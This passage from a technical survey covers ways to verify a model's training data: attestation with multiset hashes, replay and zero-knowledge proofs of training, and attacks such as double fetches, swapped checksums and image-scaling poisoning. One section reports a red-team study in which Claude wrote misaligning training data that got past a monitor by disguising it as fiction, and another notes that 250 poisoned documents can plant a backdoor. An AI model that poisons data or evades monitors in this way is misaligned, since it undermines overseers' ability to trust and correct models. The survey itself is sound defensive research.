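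Chantasantitam and colleagues criticise Atlas on this point. Atlas hashes whole files, which they say creates time-of-check to time-of-use risks when a program samples records from the dataset during training. The criticism is fair for datasets that stay on disk, but the weakness is the later read, not the whole-file hash, which PAL\*M also uses for datasets that fit in memory. (They also point out that Atlas doesn't include the GPU in the part of the system it protects.)

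### Linking the total to the publisher's hash

The regulator may have only the ordinary SHA-256 hash that the dataset's publisher posted. The quote contains a 2,048-bit product instead, and there is no way to calculate one from the other. PAL\*M therefore has a separate operation called measurement binding. The protected program takes a dataset D, computes both its ordinary hash h(D) and its multiset hash MSH(D), and signs a statement containing

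h(h(D) ‖ MSH(D)).

Anyone who has the two values can hash them together and check that the result matches the statement. The team has to do this only once per dataset, no matter how many models it trains.

Since language models train on tokens rather than on the published text, the regulator needs a chain of three statements:

| Statement | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The publisher's hash of the text | The multiset hash of the text |
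| Preprocessing | The multiset hash of the text | The multiset hash of the token sequences |
| Training | The multiset hash of the token sequences | The hash of the model |

Each statement must start from the value that the previous one ended with. If someone changes the token file between preprocessing and training, the third statement won't start from the value that the second ended with.

The binding step could have the same gap if the program reads the file twice, once to compute the SHA-256 hash and again to compute the multiset hash. The host could supply the approved text for the first read and an altered version for the second. The hardware would then sign a statement linking the publisher's hash to the altered dataset, and every later check against the multiset hash would accept that dataset. The definition of binding requires both hashes to come from the same dataset, but it doesn't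 require a single pass. A safe program would read each piece of the file once and use that copy for both hashes.

Binding 1% of BookCorpus took 337.5 seconds. At the same rate, the full collection would take a little over nine hours.

### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that looks for flaws in security protocols. The user describes each step as a rule, specifies which messages pass through the attacker, and states what should always be true. Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that would make one of these statements false. It treats hashes and signatures as unbreakable.

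In PAL\*M's threat model, the attacker controls the disk, so when the protected program requests the record at some position, the attacker can return anything. Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled four versions of the protocol, covering datasets in memory and on disk, with public and private outputs. Tamarin verified each version in at most a minute and a half.

The results for datasets on disk include the following:

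- If a verifier accepts a quote for a dataset that isn't empty, the protected program really did run on the records that the quote describes.
- The quoting enclave signed the quote, and did so only after checking the processor's authentication code.
- The trust domain started with the software that the quote names.
- The attacker never learns the secret keys from the protocol's messages.

These results depend on simplifications. For example, the modelled program requests records in order (positions 1, 2, 3 and so on), whereas a real loader usually shuffles them. One verified statement is that two runs with the same multiset produce the same output. That makes sense if both runs read the records in sequence, but with shuffling, two runs can have the same multiset hash and still produce different models, because the order affects the weights.

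Tamarin also didn't derive the link between equal multisets and equal order. Chantasantitam and colleagues gave Tamarin this link as an assumption and refer to a manual proof. That proof, the reduction to hash collisions from the previous section, shows that every record matches the position the program requested, but not that two runs requested the positions in the same order.

The Tamarin model also represents training very simply. In the published rules, each step's output depends on the operation and the current batch, but not on the model that the previous step produced. This is enough to follow data through the protocol, but it wouldn't reveal an error in how a training program carries weights from one batch to the next. The Tamarin model also treats the trust domain and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so the analysis doesn't cover what happens if the host reassigns the GPU.

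### Does the design rule out a double fetch?

The formal model assumes that there is no gap between hashing a batch and training on it. In its rule for processing a batch, the program receives the batch from the disk once and uses that copy for both the multiset hash and the training step. An implementation is safe if it follows this rule exactly, but not if it hashes the mapped bytes and later reads them again to build the batch. Tamarin can't distinguish between these implementations because it doesn't examine the code.

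Chantasantitam and colleagues' description of PAL\*M suggests that it reads the data only once. They say it measures data only after loading it into protected memory, which the host can't change. But if the operating system drops a page of a mapped file between the hash and a second read, it reloads that page from a disk the attacker controls.

That would be rare because the interval is short, though it is longer than for an ordinary hash. Hashing a small record takes microseconds, but adding it to the multiset hash takes more than two milliseconds, mostly for arithmetic the program does after reading the record. If the loader rereads the mapped file after this arithmetic, the page is exposed to changes for hundreds of times as long as with an ordinary hash.

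PAL\*M is written in Python on top of PyTorch and Hugging Face's Datasets library, so whether it fetches each record only once depends on where the measurement happens and whether the record is already a separate copy by then. The source code would settle this. Chantasantitam and colleagues promised to release it after peer review, but no public version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Until it does, the safest conclusion is that the design allows a single fetch but doesn't guarantee one.

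### How much time it adds

Chantasantitam and colleagues compared each task with the same task on the same kind of protected machine without any measurement. The figures therefore leave out the slowdown from the protected machine itself. These are the results for memory-mapped datasets:

| Task | Without measurement | With measurement | Overhead as a share of total time | Increase over baseline |
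|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute statistics, BookCorpus | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.5% | 74% |
| Preprocessing, 1% of BookCorpus | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.6% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| MMLU test, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Translation test, Llama 3.1 8B | 120.94 min | 121.55 min | 0.5% | 0.5% |

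The published percentages are the extra time divided by the total time, including the measurement. The last column shows overhead in the usual sense, as the increase over the baseline. The two figures are close for training but differ widely for attribute statistics, where a published overhead of 42.5% means that the task took 74% longer.

GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, with 124 million parameters. The fine-tuning tests used about 52,000 instruction-response pairs and three larger models: Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Phi-4-Mini, with about 4 billion each. The highest published overhead for fine-tuning is 2.27%, for Phi-4-Mini, but the published times for that run, 170.48 minutes with measurement and 168.16 without, give an overhead of 1.4%. Based on the published times, Gemma 3 had the highest overhead, at 2.1%.

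The overhead from measuring every record is hard to separate from ordinary variation in running time. Without any measurement, fine-tuning Gemma took 325 minutes with the dataset in memory and 362 minutes with it on disk, while fine-tuning Llama was about ten minutes faster with the dataset on disk. Both differences are larger than the measurement overhead.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, the published overhead ranged from 7.69% for Gemma to 11.24% for Llama. The abstract's figure of less than 11% for common operations is slightly too low.

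Loading the dataset into memory and hashing it once took much less time, adding 0.014% to the time for training GPT-2 and 0.021% to the time for attribute statistics. All of the test datasets fit in memory. BookCorpus took up 5.5 gigabytes, and the virtual machine had 128. After the first read, the page cache could have supplied the records without another disk read. The tests therefore give a good idea of how long the hashing takes, but not of how the system performs when it has to keep rereading a huge dataset from the untrusted disk.

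### Why the overhead varies so much

Measuring a record took between 2.29 and 2.57 milliseconds in every task. What varied was the time the program spent on the record otherwise. If that is c, and the measurement takes m, then the task should take longer by a fraction of about

m / c.

For GPT-2, the baseline works out to about 42 milliseconds per record, and the measurement took 2.44 milliseconds. The formula gives an increase of 5.8%, close to the actual 5.9%. Fine-tuning Llama took about 300 milliseconds per record, so the same measurement would add less than 1%. Computing the attribute statistics took about 2.2 milliseconds per record, less than the measurement.

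For attribute statistics, the formula predicts an increase of 118%, well above the actual 74%. The loader can prepare later records while the program is still working on earlier ones, so some of the measuring doesn't add to the total time. Some of the GPU tasks slowed down more than predicted. Fine-tuning Llama, for example, took 1.4% longer instead of the predicted 0.8%, probably because the GPU sometimes had to wait for data.

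The length of a record makes little difference to how long it takes to measure. In the attribute test, BookCorpus had 74 million records averaging about 74 bytes, roughly a sentence each. For training, Chantasantitam and colleagues joined the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Measuring a sentence took 2.54 milliseconds, and measuring a sequence took 2.44. Nearly all of that time goes into calculations with 2,048-bit numbers, which the program must do once per record, whatever its length.

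This makes datasets of short records very slow to measure. An ordinary hash of BookCorpus in memory took three seconds, but with the multiset hash, eight parallel workers each spent more than six and a half hours on the same text. Grouping sentences into longer records before measuring them would avoid most of this work.

PAL\*M also has to hash the model, which took about 27 seconds for Llama's 15 gigabytes. That is negligible in a fine-tuning run of more than four hours, but it nearly tripled the time needed for a signed statement about a single answer, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. In a chat session with 50 prompts, the program had to hash the model only once, and the total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds.

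### What a trillion tokens would take

None of the tests came close to the size of a modern pretraining dataset, so the following figures are extrapolations. A trillion tokens make about 977 million records of 1,024 tokens. At 2.44 milliseconds each, measuring all of them once would take

977,000,000 × 0.00244 s ≈ 2.4 million seconds,

or about 28 days on one processor core. Since the multiset hash lets workers calculate separate totals and multiply them at the end, eight cores could do it in three and a half days, and 256 cores in under three hours. With records of 8,192 tokens, like those in the earlier 800-gigabyte example, a single core would need only three and a half days.

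Measuring every record takes little time compared with training. The arithmetic needed to train on each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 65 times as much as GPT-2, while the measurement time per record stays the same. The overhead wouldn't fall by the full factor of 65, because large training runs use their GPUs more efficiently than this test probably did, but it should be well below 6%.

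A different multiset hash could reduce the measurement overhead further. Chantasantitam and colleagues chose the multiplicative version because it is simple and many software libraries support it. They also tried a version based on an elliptic curve, a set of points that a program can add in any order. This version uses 256-bit numbers instead of 2,048-bit ones, and it reduced the overhead by 47% in the attribute test. If the same reduction applied to a trillion tokens, the 28 days would become about 15.

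The program first has to turn each record's hash into a point on the curve. The tested version does this by trial and error, changing the value slightly and trying again if the hash doesn't correspond to a point. Some records need more attempts than others, so someone who can time the program may learn something about their contents. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore recommend this method only for public datasets. For private ones, they suggest a method that always follows the same steps.

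### Partial reads and many machines

PAL\*M requires the program to read every record exactly once. This works for training a language model in one pass over its whole dataset. The mathematics would also allow records to be skipped or repeated, because a verifier who knows how often the loader read each record can still calculate the correct total. For programs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree instead. A binding statement could link the root of the tree to the multiset hash.

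Training on many machines is a bigger obstacle. The prototype is designed for models that fit in one GPU's memory, which was 96 gigabytes in the tests. Large language models are trained on thousands of GPUs in many computers, each of which reads part of the dataset. In principle, each computer could sign a quote for its part, and the verifier could multiply the totals to get the total for the whole dataset.

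But the machines also exchange gradients throughout the run. Even if every machine reads the right records, a single compromised one can send false gradients to the others and affect the final model. The verifier would need evidence that all the gradients came from machines with valid quotes, and a way to check thousands of quotes together. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave these problems for future work, so PAL\*M doesn't yet show that anyone could verify a large pretraining run this way.

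### Follow-up work

The same group has since begun to study attacks inside the trust domain. A quote identifies the software that the trust domain started with, but an attacker may exploit a flaw in that software later. In *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a master's thesis on both projects, Chantasantitam (2026) gives the example of an attacker who corrupts a model's weights in memory after the system has measured them, in which case the quote would still look correct.

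*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system for detecting such changes. EVOLVE modifies the program so that nearly every write to memory goes through a monitor in the trust domain's firmware. The monitor also checks calls whose destination the program chooses while running. If any code other than the requested operation writes to the output, the monitor records a violation, which appears in the signed statement.

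EVOLVE can't yet protect a training run like those in the PAL\*M tests. It works only on ordinary processors, because the monitor doesn't detect what a GPU writes to its own memory. It is also designed for programs that run without a full operating system, but NVIDIA's drivers need one. In tests with small classifiers, handling a request took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, so programs that write often and calculate little slow down the most.

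According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, a system called Sentry checks datasets and models against signed hashes as they enter the GPU's memory. PAL\*M measures a record earlier, when the loader samples it, and relies on the trust domain's software to pass the same record on to the GPU.

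## How can an outsider check a trainer who owns the disk?

Suppose again that a regulator has approved records A to E, and a trainer wants to replace C with X, the unlicensed book. The trainer sends the regulator the root hash of the approved records. This hash is a commitment, so the trainer can't later pass off a different dataset as the approved one. But it doesn't show which data the model learned from.

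Hardware attestation, as in PAL\*M, helps if the regulator trusts the chip maker and believes that nobody has tampered with the machine. Otherwise, the regulator needs evidence from the training itself. Someone can repeat parts of the run and compare the results, which takes fairly little computation but easily misses a small change. Or the trainer can supply a mathematical proof covering every step, but for fine-tuning, proving a step currently takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

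### Repeating parts of the run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term proof-of-training-data for any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. In the paper's protocol, the trainer hands over a training transcript containing the dataset, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training.

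The verifier can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, load the earlier one, and train on the records that the trainer claims to have used in between. Let W be the earlier checkpoint, W′ the later one and V the verifier's own result. V won't equal W′ exactly, because GPUs round differently from run to run. The verifier therefore accepts if

‖V − W′‖ / ½(‖V − W‖ + ‖W′ − W‖) < ε,

which means that the mismatch is small compared with how far the weights moved. Repeating the whole run this way would cost as much as training. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing so would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined.

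They therefore add a cheaper test, based on the fact that a language model briefly predicts text it has just trained on better than other text. For each sampled record, the verifier computes

memorisation = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. In tests with GPT-2, the average score for each segment of the data peaked at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. If a trainer invents a checkpoint instead of training, the peak is missing. Running the new tests on 1% of the records costs about 1.3% as much as the training run, not counting any segments that the verifier repeats.

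The trainer also has to derive its random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r),

where r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines both the initial weights and the reading order. If the trainer finishes a run and then invents a more respectable dataset to report, that dataset will give a different seed and a different order, and the memorisation peaks will be in the wrong places.

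This doesn't stop a trainer who commits to A to E and uses the correct order but substitutes X for C. The verifier can't test the model's memory of X without knowing about X, and will notice that C is missing only if C is in the sample. In the GPT-2 tests, the memorisation test missed even a segment with 50% extra data. Repeating that segment of training revealed the addition, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape all their tests. They don't claim to detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The method also gives the verifier access to the data and the weights, which many companies would refuse.

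### A record of every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make the trainer commit to every step instead of every thousandth. Their system works like this:

1. Before a step, it records a hash of the batch, a short summary of the weights called a sketch, and a hash of the optimiser state (the running averages that many training methods keep).
2. After the step, it records the new sketch and the new optimiser hash.
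3. It hashes these records together with a random one-time number, generated on the trainer's machine, to get a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. If that number is at most p, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared training program on the recorded batch, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one in a hash chain.

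The order of these steps matters because the trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the system will check it.

A trainer who uses an unapproved batch X in place of an approved batch C can record the hash of either one. If the trainer records the hash of X, the regulator will see that the batch doesn't belong to the approved dataset. If the trainer records the hash of C, replaying the training with C will produce different weights. The second case includes a double fetch, where the batch is swapped after it is hashed but before it is used for training. A hash alone can't detect this, but a replay can, because it compares the trainer's weights with those the recorded batch would have produced.

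The record also contains a hash for every run of L consecutive tokens, so an outsider can look up whether a particular passage was in the training data.

The sketch has to be fast enough to compute at every step. For each row of a weight matrix, the system stores a few fixed combinations of the weights. For example, if a row has four weights and the system stores only their sum, changing one weight changes the sum, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 doesn't. With l random combinations per row, a change to a row must alter at least l + 1 of its weights to leave the sketch the same.

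In tests that replayed 1% of the training steps of a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This is much less than the overhead of repeating the run, but it still adds substantially to the cost of a large one.

### How many false steps does replay catch?

Suppose the trainer falsifies k steps, and the system replays each step with probability p. All k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of detecting at least one is

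P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| False steps | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |

Whatever the length of the run, if the system replays 1% of steps, the chance of detection reaches 95% only when the trainer falsifies at least 299 steps. To catch a single false step with the same probability, the system would have to replay 95% of the run.

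A trainer can lower the chance of detection by concentrating the false data in fewer steps. A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences of 1,024 tokens. If a shuffle puts them in 98 different steps, an outsider who replays 1% of steps has a 63% chance of detecting the book. But one step in the GPT-2 tests by Choi and colleagues used 480 such sequences. The whole book would fit in a single step of that size, and the chance of detection would fall to 1%. A fixed reading order doesn't prevent this, because the trainer can choose to replace records that fall in the same step.

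The same applies to the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly's group. Spread over 250 steps, they would be detected with a probability of 92%, but packed into ten steps, only 9.6%. (Packing them so tightly might weaken the backdoor, since each step moves the weights only a short way.)

Liu and Sharma found that detection rates in their tests closely matched their predictions for swapped, added and missing data. Their formal guarantee is weaker than the formula above. A replay compares the sketch and the full optimiser state, but the signed record includes only one randomly chosen weight. If someone alters 1,000 of two billion weights without changing the sketch or the optimiser state, that one weight has a one in two million chance of revealing the change. This matters mainly if the trainer edits the weights directly, because training on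 a different data record normally changes the optimiser state too.

### Who runs the replay?

The replay runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the training program and the checking program may work together to cheat. The check therefore depends on a small component called the attestor, which holds the signing keys and measures the rest of the software. In the fast version of the system, the attestor is an obfuscated program, whose developers have scrambled its code to make it hard to understand or modify. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code, or alter it without invalidating the record.

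That is a strong assumption about a program running on someone else's computer. Parts of the checking code share a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection of those parts as "best-effort". Their main application is a public leaderboard for research models, where few people would spend months reverse-engineering a program to get a better rank. A company hiding an unlicensed dataset from a regulator has more to gain from doing so, and more engineers to do it. Liu and Sharma's alternative is for the attestor to prove cryptographically that it ran correctly, which would be slower.

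Retries are another weak point. In the fast version, the attestor also generates the one-time number. The verifier allows one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a trainer could start again whenever a replay caught it. Liu and Sharma say that at p = 1%, a dishonest trainer would need about 100 full runs on average to get one accepted, but this holds only when about 458 steps are false. With one false step, the first run passes 99% of the time.

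The trainer may not even need a new run. If it can save the machine's entire memory, including the attestor's, before a false step, it could restore that memory after an unlucky draw and do the step honestly. Protected machines are vulnerable to the same kind of rollback after a crash. The verifier could prevent the trainer from doing this by drawing the random number itself after receiving each step's record, but it would then have to stay in contact throughout the run.

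The regulator also has to check the initial weights, which may come from an earlier, unrecorded run on X. Liu and Sharma give the verifier these weights and assume that inspection would reveal anything hidden in them. For training from scratch, the seed rule from Choi and colleagues is safer because anyone with the seed can recompute the initial weights. A trainer could also hide data inside the training program, so Liu and Sharma's system measures the compiled program's size.

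### Paying a deposit, or checking one block at a time

A customer who hires a company to fine-tune a model has a similar problem, but can put conditions in the contract. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts the company's work by default and spot-checks it. The company first commits to its saved states on a blockchain. A random draw then selects training intervals, and a committee replays them and compares gradients, allowing differences up to a tolerance set in advance from honest runs on different GPUs.

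The system detected all the ordinary deviations tested, such as skipped batches and altered data, and no attack designed to stay within the tolerance manipulated the model. The system added 14.3% to the computation. Saving states only every 2,000 steps reduced storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with saving every step. The system targets only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients. It also needs an honest majority on the committee, whose members see the evidence.

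The company also pays a deposit, which it loses if the committee catches it. This can deter cheating even when detection is unlikely. If cheating is worth G to the company, the committee detects it with probability q, and the deposit is D, cheating loses money on average when

D > G(1 − q) / q.

To deter a single false step that has a 1% chance of detection, the deposit must be more than 99 times the gain from cheating. The company may be able to afford that if it would cheat only to save some computing time, but a deposit won't deter an attacker who values a backdoor more than the money.

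*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who aren't allowed to see the model's weights. It divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The company trains on ordinary GPUs, saves the values at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment on the company's processors replays them. The customer still has to trust that hardware, but only for the check.

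Swapped data may be harder to find this way than the number of blocks suggests. If the company trains on X, claims to have used C, and otherwise saves the true values, the blocks for the middle layers will pass because their saved inputs and outputs agree. In a language model, the tokens enter at the first layer and serve as the correct answers at the last, so only those two blocks should fail. A customer worried mainly about swapped data could check the first and last layers more often.

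### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the trainer first rewrites the calculation as equations in a finite field and commits to all the values, including the data, the weights and all intermediate results. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false.

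Much of training is matrix multiplication, which involves computing very long sums. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a claim about a sum with 2ⁿ terms through n short rounds of questions, so a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The verifier does little work, but the trainer has to process all the remaining terms in every round.

Such a proof covers every step, so it can catch a single false one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a commitment to the dataset. If the trainer swaps in a record that isn't allowed, or skips or reorders an update, the proof fails, except with negligible probability. The regulator wants this guarantee, but the time needed to produce the proof is an obstacle.

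*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves a committed model came from training on a committed dataset. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, each iteration took 22 minutes to prove. The final proof was 1.36 megabytes, and checking it took about a tenth of a second however long the training lasted. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of about 15 minutes per iteration, at which rate 10,000 iterations would take 104 days to prove.

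Proofs for larger models mostly cover LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved complete LoRA steps for models with up to 13 billion parameters. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a 1,000-step run that takes about four minutes would need nearly three days of proving. That is slow but possible for, say, a medical model that a hospital will use for years.

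Pretraining is harder to prove than LoRA fine-tuning because it changes all the weights and takes far more steps. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total and could run on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handled one layer at a time.

Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a property of the finished model instead of proving its training. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and this time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The proof doesn't show which dataset the trainer used, but a regulator who suspects that the data included X could request the model's loss on X. An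 unusually low loss would be a reason to investigate.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model while following the algorithm exactly, so even a valid proof of every step leaves the trainer some influence. They instead prove that the model is close to the mathematically best one, but this works only for convex problems, which excludes neural networks. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset, which limits the trainer's choice of seed but doesn't remove it, because the trainer still picks r and can train several models and report only one.

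Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose combining proofs with sampling. The trainer would publish a Merkle root of its dataset before the run and further roots at every step, and would prove only the parts an auditor selects. Devices on the network cables would independently record what the machines send each other, because a trainer that makes all the commitments itself could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, not counting the proofs, and expect a working prototype to take about three years. Since the auditor would check only a sample, a single false step would probably still go undetected.

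### What disclosure rules can ask for

Current rules require much less than any of these methods could provide. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act. The California law requires generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and the EU law also requires a summary. OpenAI's statement under the California law mentions publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, a description that nobody could compare with a dataset hash.

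The EU can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, while California's law names no agency to enforce it and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues compare this with American food labels. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the responsible agencies later stopped random testing.

Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers not to require disclosures that nobody can verify, unless they also set up a way to verify them. By that standard, a rule could already require developers to file a root hash of the dataset before training. Filing one takes little effort. It doesn't prove that the developer trained on that data, but it prevents the developer from giving a court a cleaned-up version years later. A rule could also require developers to keep checkpoints, seeds and a record of the order in which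 the data was read, and to let an auditor choose segments of the training run to repeat afterward. That would catch a trainer who replaced a large part of the dataset, but probably not one who secretly added a single book.

Shen and colleagues suggest researching a stricter requirement, a public proof that every training step used only data from the original commitment. With current methods, a regulator could reasonably demand such a proof for some fine-tuning runs, but not for pretraining a large model.

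They also warn that hashes are too exact for some purposes. An author may want to know whether a developer trained on her novel, but a copy with different line breaks or a few corrected typos has a different hash, so a search for the original's hash will miss it. This isn't a problem for a regulator who wants to know whether the trainer used exactly the approved files. Answering the author would require a rule for how similar two texts must be to count as the same, and the developer would have to search the data rather than its hashes.

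## What can still go wrong when every read is measured?

Checking a record at every read only confirms that its bytes match the reference value. The check will still pass if the record was already harmful when the team computed that value, or if an attacker can replace the value. After the check, the loader may resize or cut the record before the model receives it, and the checked copy could also be altered in memory.

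### Data that was poisoned before the first hash

If one of the million documents was poisoned before Monday, Monday's hash covers the poisoned version. Every later check will then pass, and the model will get the poisoned document. To catch the poison, the team depends on whatever scan it ran before computing the hash.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of scan at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had Claude write training data meant to misalign a small research model while still getting past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough tries it succeeded, mostly by disguising the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play.

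The test deliberately favoured the attacker. Someone who posts poison on the web can't usually try it on the developer's monitor first, though an insider might be able to. Anthropic also has defences besides this monitor. Still, a clean scan followed by a matching hash is weak evidence that a dataset is harmless.

The hash does help after training. If the model misbehaves, or the team gets a better monitor, the team can search the exact data the model learned from. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines one way to search. It takes models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and tests whether the gradients of those code examples point in a similar direction to the gradients of the models' harmful outputs. If they do, an investigator could start from a harmful answer and rank the training records by gradient similarity. This requires a harmful answer, so it won't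 find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Replacing the reference value

Husain, Qiao and colleagues (2012), in *How to Bypass Verified Boot Security in Chromium OS*, attacked the open-source operating system behind the software on Google's Chromebooks. To verify itself at startup, Chromium OS hashed the part of the disk that held the system and compared the result with a hash stored in another part of the same disk.

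Husain and colleagues removed a computer's disk, copied their own versions over both the system and the part that stores its hash, and put the disk back. The computer started without a warning and began sending the user's browsing history to another machine. An attacker who controls both parts can store a hash that matches the altered system, or turn the check off. Copying took about ten minutes, and a second method that edited the existing system took 53 seconds.

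The attack probably wouldn't work on a current Chromebook, because its read-only firmware verifies a signature covering the kernel and the root hash stored with it. Husain and colleagues ran their 2012 tests on versions of the system they had built from source, and the root hash in those versions was unsigned.

Their proposed fix keeps a password-protected copy of the startup settings and compares it with the current settings before the user logs in, which takes about a fifth of a second. But the comparison script is on the same disk. They argue that a user would notice if the script were missing, but an attacker could replace it with one that always reports a match.

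Training teams can easily make the same mistake. Many datasets come with a checksum file in the same folder as the data, and an account that can replace a document can usually replace the checksum file too. A dm-verity root hash stored in a settings file on the storage server is no safer.

A publisher's signature prevents this if the private key stays off the storage server and the loader has the matching public key built in. A signature protects the manifest that Stokes and colleagues propose in the same way. The signature should cover the dataset's name and version as well as the root hash. However, someone may steal the key, or a dishonest publisher may sign one root hash for the regulator and another for the trainer.

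A public append-only log makes such double-dealing visible. Its operator keeps all the signed values in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Suppose the log has four entries with the hashes 12, 45, 33 and 80. Under the toy rule from the earlier Merkle tree example, its root is 66. After four more entries, the root is 91. To show that the old entries are still there, the operator supplies one value, 99, which is the root of the four new ones. Anyone who saved the old root can calculate

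3 × 66 + 7 × 99 = 891,

which ends in 91, as it should. If the operator had changed one of the first four entries, the old root would no longer lead to the new one (with a real hash function in place of the toy rule). Proving that a particular entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The log doesn't stop anyone from adding a false entry, so the publisher has to watch for entries it didn't make. The log's operator could also show different roots to different people, who would discover this only by comparing the roots they were shown.

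### When the model receives something else

Between the check and the training step, the loader may decode, resize, crop or tokenise a record. The model then trains on the result, which the team may never have inspected.

An image-scaling attack exploits this. Suppose a team inspects photographs at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and the loader shrinks them to 256 × 256. Each pixel of the small picture replaces a block of 16. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels can make a picture that looks like a dog at full size and like a cat after shrinking. The file never changes after the inspection, so all its hashes match.

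How well this works depends on the scaling method. Take a block of light grey pixels, all with a brightness of 200 out of 255, and suppose the attacker darkens one of them to 20:

| Scaling method | Pixels used per block | Brightness after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 20 |
| Average of the four central pixels, including the dark one | 4 | 155 |
| Average of the whole block | 16 | 189 |

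To get down to 20 with the second method, the attacker has to darken four pixels out of 16, which people would probably notice. But if the original is 4,096 pixels wide, each block has 256 pixels, and four pixels are less than 2% of the block. Averaging the whole block is much safer, because the attacker has to darken the block as a whole, so the large picture will look wrong too.

The team can also shrink the pictures before inspecting them, then store and hash the small versions. Later checks will cover the pixels the model receives. Without compression, the small versions take up a sixteenth of the space, so each read is also faster. The team should keep the small versions rather than recreate them, since another version of the image software may round a few pixels differently and change the hash.

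Text has similar problems. A filter may read a whole document, while the loader keeps only the first 1,024 tokens. If the document quotes a false claim and then refutes it, the model may be trained on only the claim. Someone who edits the tokeniser's vocabulary file can make the same text produce different tokens, so the team has to measure that file too.

If an outsider needs evidence, the team can attest the transformation. Schnabl and colleagues do this for models with a program in a trusted execution environment. The program hashes a model, compresses it, hashes the result, and signs a statement linking the two hashes. The signed statement goes into a public log. Anyone who accepts the original's hash can then accept the compressed model as a version of the original. PAL\*M's preprocessing statement works the same way for datasets.

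Such a statement shows which program produced the output but not whether the output is good. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version. An attested program that uses nearest-neighbour scaling will still turn the dog into a cat, so someone has to inspect the results or at least the choice of method.

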